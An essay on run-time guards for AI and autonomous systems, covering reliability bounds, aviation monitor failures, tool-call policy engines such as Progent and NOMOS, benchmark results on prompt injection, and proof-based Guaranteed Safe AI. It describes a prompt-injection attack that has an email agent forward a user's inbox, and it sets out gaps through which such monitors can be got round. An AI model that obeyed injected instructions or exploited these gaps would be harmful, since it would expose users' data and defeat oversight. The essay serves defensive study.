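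A guard can use a much simpler model of its surroundings, in which every object is an obstacle with a safety margin around it. It then doesn't need to distinguish a bicycle from a vehicle, but it would also brake for many objects that were never going to be in the way.

Automatic emergency braking illustrates the choice between a simple guard and one that uses machine learning. In their workshop paper *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can strongly assure such a system for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it can brake for no reason, or brake hard when gentler braking a little earlier would have been enough, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. It also doesn't protect against other hazards. A guard with learned perception could detect more kinds of danger and respond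 earlier and more gently, but nobody can give strong assurance that it will.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using two guards, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits while it continues to run, and an assured shutdown system as the last resort. In a car, the main controller might recognize a cardboard box ahead and plan to drive over it. The emergency brake, which detects only an obstruction, would stop the car abruptly. An intermediate guard with learned perception could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. This guard doesn't need strong assurance, because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. It needs its own perception, though, because otherwise a pedestrian missing from the main controller's model would also be missing from the guard's.

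This arrangement is sensible, but its assurance still comes from the emergency brake and covers only the hazards the brake can handle. Sometimes it is easier to change the task. A shuttle bus on an isolated track, for example, doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic, so a simple guard may be enough.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a controller fails dangerously in one situation out of 1,000, and its guard also fails in one out of 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct rate of joint failure, one in a million, only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely.

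But some situations are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, that each system fails in 10% of these, and that neither ever fails in the rest. Each system then fails once in 1,000 situations overall. The chance that both fail in the same situation is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a real case in which another car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi in San Francisco. They doubt that any test set would have included this.

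Testing can't establish independence either, because joint failures should be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, to show by testing alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to multiply probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University, had worked on the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had two channels that could each shut the reactor down. The main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The second was hard-wired and much simpler, so such a claim was at least possible.

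Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail at its safety task, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the main channel fails when it has to act, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the main one does. Then

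P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel, which either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the conditions. Knowing that it contains a fault therefore doesn't change the probability that the main channel will fail this time. If each probability is 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

The same reasoning applies to a guard that monitors a controller, with the controller's failure rate in place of p_A. If the controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one undetected failure per million hours. Preventing an accident also depends on the backup working when the guard activates it.

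The calculation also depends on estimates of p_A and p_B, which are never exact and may be linked. If the main channel fails in testing, for example, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect the simple channel too. Both channels may also rely on the same sensor. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such common causes by adding a term, C, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. In their example, the main channel has a failure probability of 10⁻³ and the simple one a 10⁻² chance of imperfection, which gives 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the simple channel's chance of imperfection tenfold, to 10⁻³, would only reduce this to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Further effort is then better spent on the requirements and the shared equipment.

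The estimates are also uncertain. Testing can support a figure for the main channel down to about 10⁻⁴, but only if the tests match the situations the system will meet in use. This condition is a serious problem for a machine-learned controller, which may meet new situations or be updated often. ASTM counts easy updates as an advantage of run-time assurance. An update to the controller leaves the guard's verification intact, but it can change p_A. Littlewood and Rushby considered values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

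The bound is of little use when the guard depends on learned perception. Nobody would claim that a system for recognising pedestrians will never miss one, so p_B is close to 1 for a guard that includes such a system, and the bound is roughly the failure rate of the controller alone. The guard may still prevent many accidents, but the bound doesn't reflect this.

### Needless interventions

A guard can also intervene when nothing is wrong, which none of the above covers. This fault of commission can happen whether or not the controller has failed, so the controller's reliability gives no protection against it. Littlewood and Rushby calculate its rate separately. They multiply the probability that the guard is imperfect in this respect by how often an imperfect guard would intervene needlessly, then add a term for equipment that the guard shares with the controller. They suggest that the probability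 of imperfection may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if a needless intervention is dangerous. A much higher probability is acceptable if the only result is a warning light.

Even a guard that works exactly as specified can intervene at the wrong moment. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, because its designers considered such a roll implausible. But the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

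Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor was checking the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, since the main computers could judge the fuel level more accurately. One of those computers was still calculating the right pump commands but could no longer send them, and the system had judged it the healthier of the two. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked the distribution of fuel among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

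## Can a verified wrapper make general-purpose AI safe?

The guards described so far protect machines with a known job, so engineers can list the hazards and decide what to check. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text, has no fixed job. The same model can book flights, write software or answer medical questions, and the hazards differ with the task. Companies now run many such models as agents, which use software tools to send email, move money or change files. A guard can check these tool calls before they run, because the model only produces text and another program has to turn that text into a call.

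### Following one request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks it to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. But one of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read. The model proposes to send the inbox to the attacker and then posts the summary as requested, so the user may notice nothing.

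Progent puts a policy engine between the model and its tools. The engine is a conventional program that compares each proposed call with a list of rules. Here the rules allow the agent to find Alice's email, read the 20 most recent emails, look up the user's Slack name, and send Slack messages only to that name. No rule allows it to send email, so the engine refuses the call and returns an error message. The agent then goes on to post the summary. Developers can also have the engine stop the agent or ask the user to decide.

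A language model writes the first list of rules from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker could have planted. At that point the only permission is to search for Alice's email. Once the agent has read it, the list has to grow, and an attacker could try to add permissions in the same way. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a list P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new list P′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. A conventional program makes this comparison, so a model that has fallen for an injection can't quietly give the agent new powers. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

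Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered customers a policy engine since March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The engine refuses any call that no rule allows, and it checks the call's context as well as its name and arguments. One sample rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* allows a bulk discount only if a "platinum" customer orders at least 50 items, none of them limited-edition or seasonal. The customer's status comes from the sign-in system, so the model can't invent it.

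These engines meet Anderson's tamper-proof requirement for a reference monitor fairly well, because they run outside the model and injected text can't change their code. Injected text can still mislead a person into approving a new permission, though. Anderson's completeness requirement is harder to meet. Amazon's engine covers only the calls that pass through its gateway, and one version of Progent misses tools built into the agent itself. If an agent can run its own code on a machine with an open network connection, a rule about the email tool won't keep the inbox private.

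Correctness depends on the rules as well as the engine. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no customer could get started. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer because of structural faults like this. AWS runs similar checks, which can prove, for example, that a rule requiring a customer to be both "gold" and "platinum" will never allow anything. But a rule can pass all these checks and still not be the one the company needed.

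### What the engines stop and what they cost

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents everyday tasks, such as paying bills and managing calendars, and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every new permission was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the first list of permissions and each expansion of it, no attack succeeded. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

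Yu and colleagues tested Progent and their own system, NOMOS, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model, and the cost was higher.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent with automatic rules | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the gap between the two guards could be due to chance, as could the apparent loss of performance with NOMOS. Yu and colleagues were also testing their own system against a competitor. Still, the individual failures help explain the results. One user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month". Progent wrote its rules from this request, which didn't name the recipient, so it had no basis to refuse the attacker's account number. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction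 history. This stopped the attacker, but in another task it also stopped a genuine payment, because the account number appeared only on the bill. In 8 of 288 test cases, the agent made an injected payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule permits.

Other designs also have drawbacks. Yu and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 system that tracks where data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. Agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its main configuration, compared with 84% without CaMeL.

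Newer models may not need a guard against these particular attacks. In tests reported in *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted a standard AgentDojo attack with no defence. Adding a strict list of approved payees therefore brought no measured benefit, and it cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it refused a legitimate first payment to someone new. These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 test cases.

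Resisting a fixed attack is also much easier than resisting an attacker who keeps trying. If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rule against paying unknown accounts, by contrast, blocks the hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) hypothesizes that, under repeated attack, defences that rely on a model eventually fail, while a sound rule-based monitor fails only where its policy has gaps.

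Asking a person to approve doubtful calls can cover some of those gaps, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. An attacker could cause this by triggering many requests. A fixed limit on the number of requests might help, though this is also a hypothesis in that paper.

### What rules about tool calls can't cover

Some guards decide each call before it happens and never interfere with an agent that is obeying the policy. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that such a guard can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite point, when a particular call breaks the rule. The guard therefore can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it is never too late to confirm. Nor can it hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, since that would interfere with an agent that was about to pay and then confirm. A deadline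 would make the violation definite, but the guard still couldn't make the agent send the confirmation, so Rushby's problem of faults of omission would remain.

Rules that depend on what a message means pose a separate problem. Ray imagines an email and payments assistant with three policies: send nothing after the user withdraws permission, keep the daily total paid to each recipient below a cap, and never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Enforcing the first two requires only a record of what has happened. The third also requires a classifier to detect personal information, and any such classifier makes mistakes. A stricter one misses fewer violations but blocks more innocent messages. Ray shows that, beyond a certain point, no method of deciding what to block can improve this trade-off without better information.

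The daily cap partly answers the objection that permitted steps can add up to harm. A guard that keeps a running total can stop someone from splitting a large payment into small ones. But if the cap is $1,000 per recipient, the agent can still pay 50 recipients $1,000 each unless the guard also caps the overall total.

Text causes a more basic difficulty, because an agent can do harm just by answering a question. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks on an agent's text, or attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as tricking it into recommending one seller's product over other valid choices. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user who asks an AI to rewrite a passage. The user may be a non-native speaker who wants better English or a student hiding plagiarism, and a guard can't tell which. They conclude that general ethical rules can't provide assurance,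 because a guard needs an accurate model of the situation to apply them.

### Requiring a proof

A more ambitious proposal is to accept an AI's output only if it comes with a proof of safety. It builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996 to let an operating system kernel run small programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may access only certain areas of memory. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient works out from the program what must be proved, and a small checker confirms that the proof does so. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why.

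The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro extended this to AI in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that however intelligent an AI is, it can't prove something false, so people could use its work without trusting it. An AI would discover how to do a task and write a conventional program to do it, with a proof attached. They expect that the programs people finally run will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a proof. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, would make a sequence only if given a proof that the sequence was safe.

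Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee requires. (The lead author, David Dalrymple, was at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where he ran a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.) It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
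- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Two of their examples show how much the difficulty varies. When an AI translates a program from one programming language to another, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The world model needs to cover only the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, the world model has to describe the human body. A guarantee is much easier to give when it covers only things inside the computer, which is Ammann's condition for a safety kernel on a larger scale.

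### Is the specification right, and is the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on almost any fact about that person's life. If designers use something easier to measure instead, a capable AI may satisfy the measure and still do harm. The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is to start with narrow specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend this, noting that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI can help people draft and criticise specifications, and that most other approaches to AI safety also require people to formalise what they want. This last point is a fair comparison, but it doesn't make a general guarantee any easier to achieve.

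Errors in the world model are at least as serious. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model. The probability that it does so in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε, which is hard for situations nobody has seen before.

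People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a range of things people might do and proving that the AI is safe whichever they choose. This avoids predicting what people will do, but it has the same problem as the toy car whose brakes might fail at any moment. If the range is wide enough to include everything people really do, the AI may be able to prove very few actions safe.

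Some researchers doubt that such proofs are possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate. This is a good answer, but they acknowledge that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. That also depends on facts about human cells, which have to come from observation.

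They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow. The AI's own model may be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can inspect. The AI can also correct its mistakes as it goes, whereas a guarantee has to be right in advance.

### Cheaper proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering how to do the task, specifying the program's requirements, writing the program and proving that it meets the specification. They considered the last two the really hard ones and expected AI to take them over. Their evidence was a 2022 system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a test.

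AI has since become far better at mathematics, including writing proofs that a computer can check. The shortage of people who can write such proofs used to be a strong objection to the approach, but it is now a much weaker one.

The second step remains, though, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a checker that would have to confirm both that an AI's conclusion follows from its premises and that the premises are true. Better theorem proving helps only with confirming that the conclusion follows. An AI might prove that a dose is safe for a patient who weighs 80 kilograms, and the proof would still be valid if the patient actually weighed 50. The gains should therefore come first in software, where a specification can be short and a program's surroundings are mostly other software.

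### Safe use of AI or safe AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative, but they accept its premise that testing isn't enough. They borrow an example from Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system will have seen essentially all its faults. The developers of the second will have seen about 1% of them, so fixing those will barely change how often it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that language models are like the second system, so that training away bad behaviour makes small failures rarer without doing much about serious ones.

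*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) concludes that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI", not "safe AI". It calls aligning opaque models, or making their goals and behaviour match what people want, intractable. It says regulators should look at the whole system in which a model operates and require external monitoring, separation between components and safe ways to fail. This is good advice for a bank's payment agent, since the bank knows what the agent is for and can write rules to suit.

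But work on the model itself is still necessary, even with external checks. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent with a model that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time without Progent and 0.3% with it, so the training and the guard each removed most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The model's own behaviour matters even more for harmful text, which doesn't go through a tool check. A model with harmful goals could also look for gaps in the rules, which an ordinary faulty program doesn't do, so some researchers work on the goals themselves. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, proposed designing an AI to keep learning what people want by observing them. Bloomfield and Rushby ask what happens if the person it learns from has bad intentions. An external guard would still help in that case.

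In their longer report, they also accept that it is infeasible to guard artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at essentially all tasks. They turn instead to ways of aligning the AI's goals with ours. The safety of such systems would then depend on solving alignment, which their later paper calls intractable.

This matters less if AGI is far off, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the threat from superintelligence is remote. They argue that current models lack real intelligence, and that humanity's power comes more from cooperation and culture than from individual intelligence. They would rather focus on harm from systems only slightly more capable than today's. But in their longer report they concede that AGI could be developed soon, and they remark on how fast AI improved in the six months after the report's first edition. This makes it risky to postpone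 alignment work on the assumption that there is plenty of time, though it doesn't show when AI will become too capable to guard.
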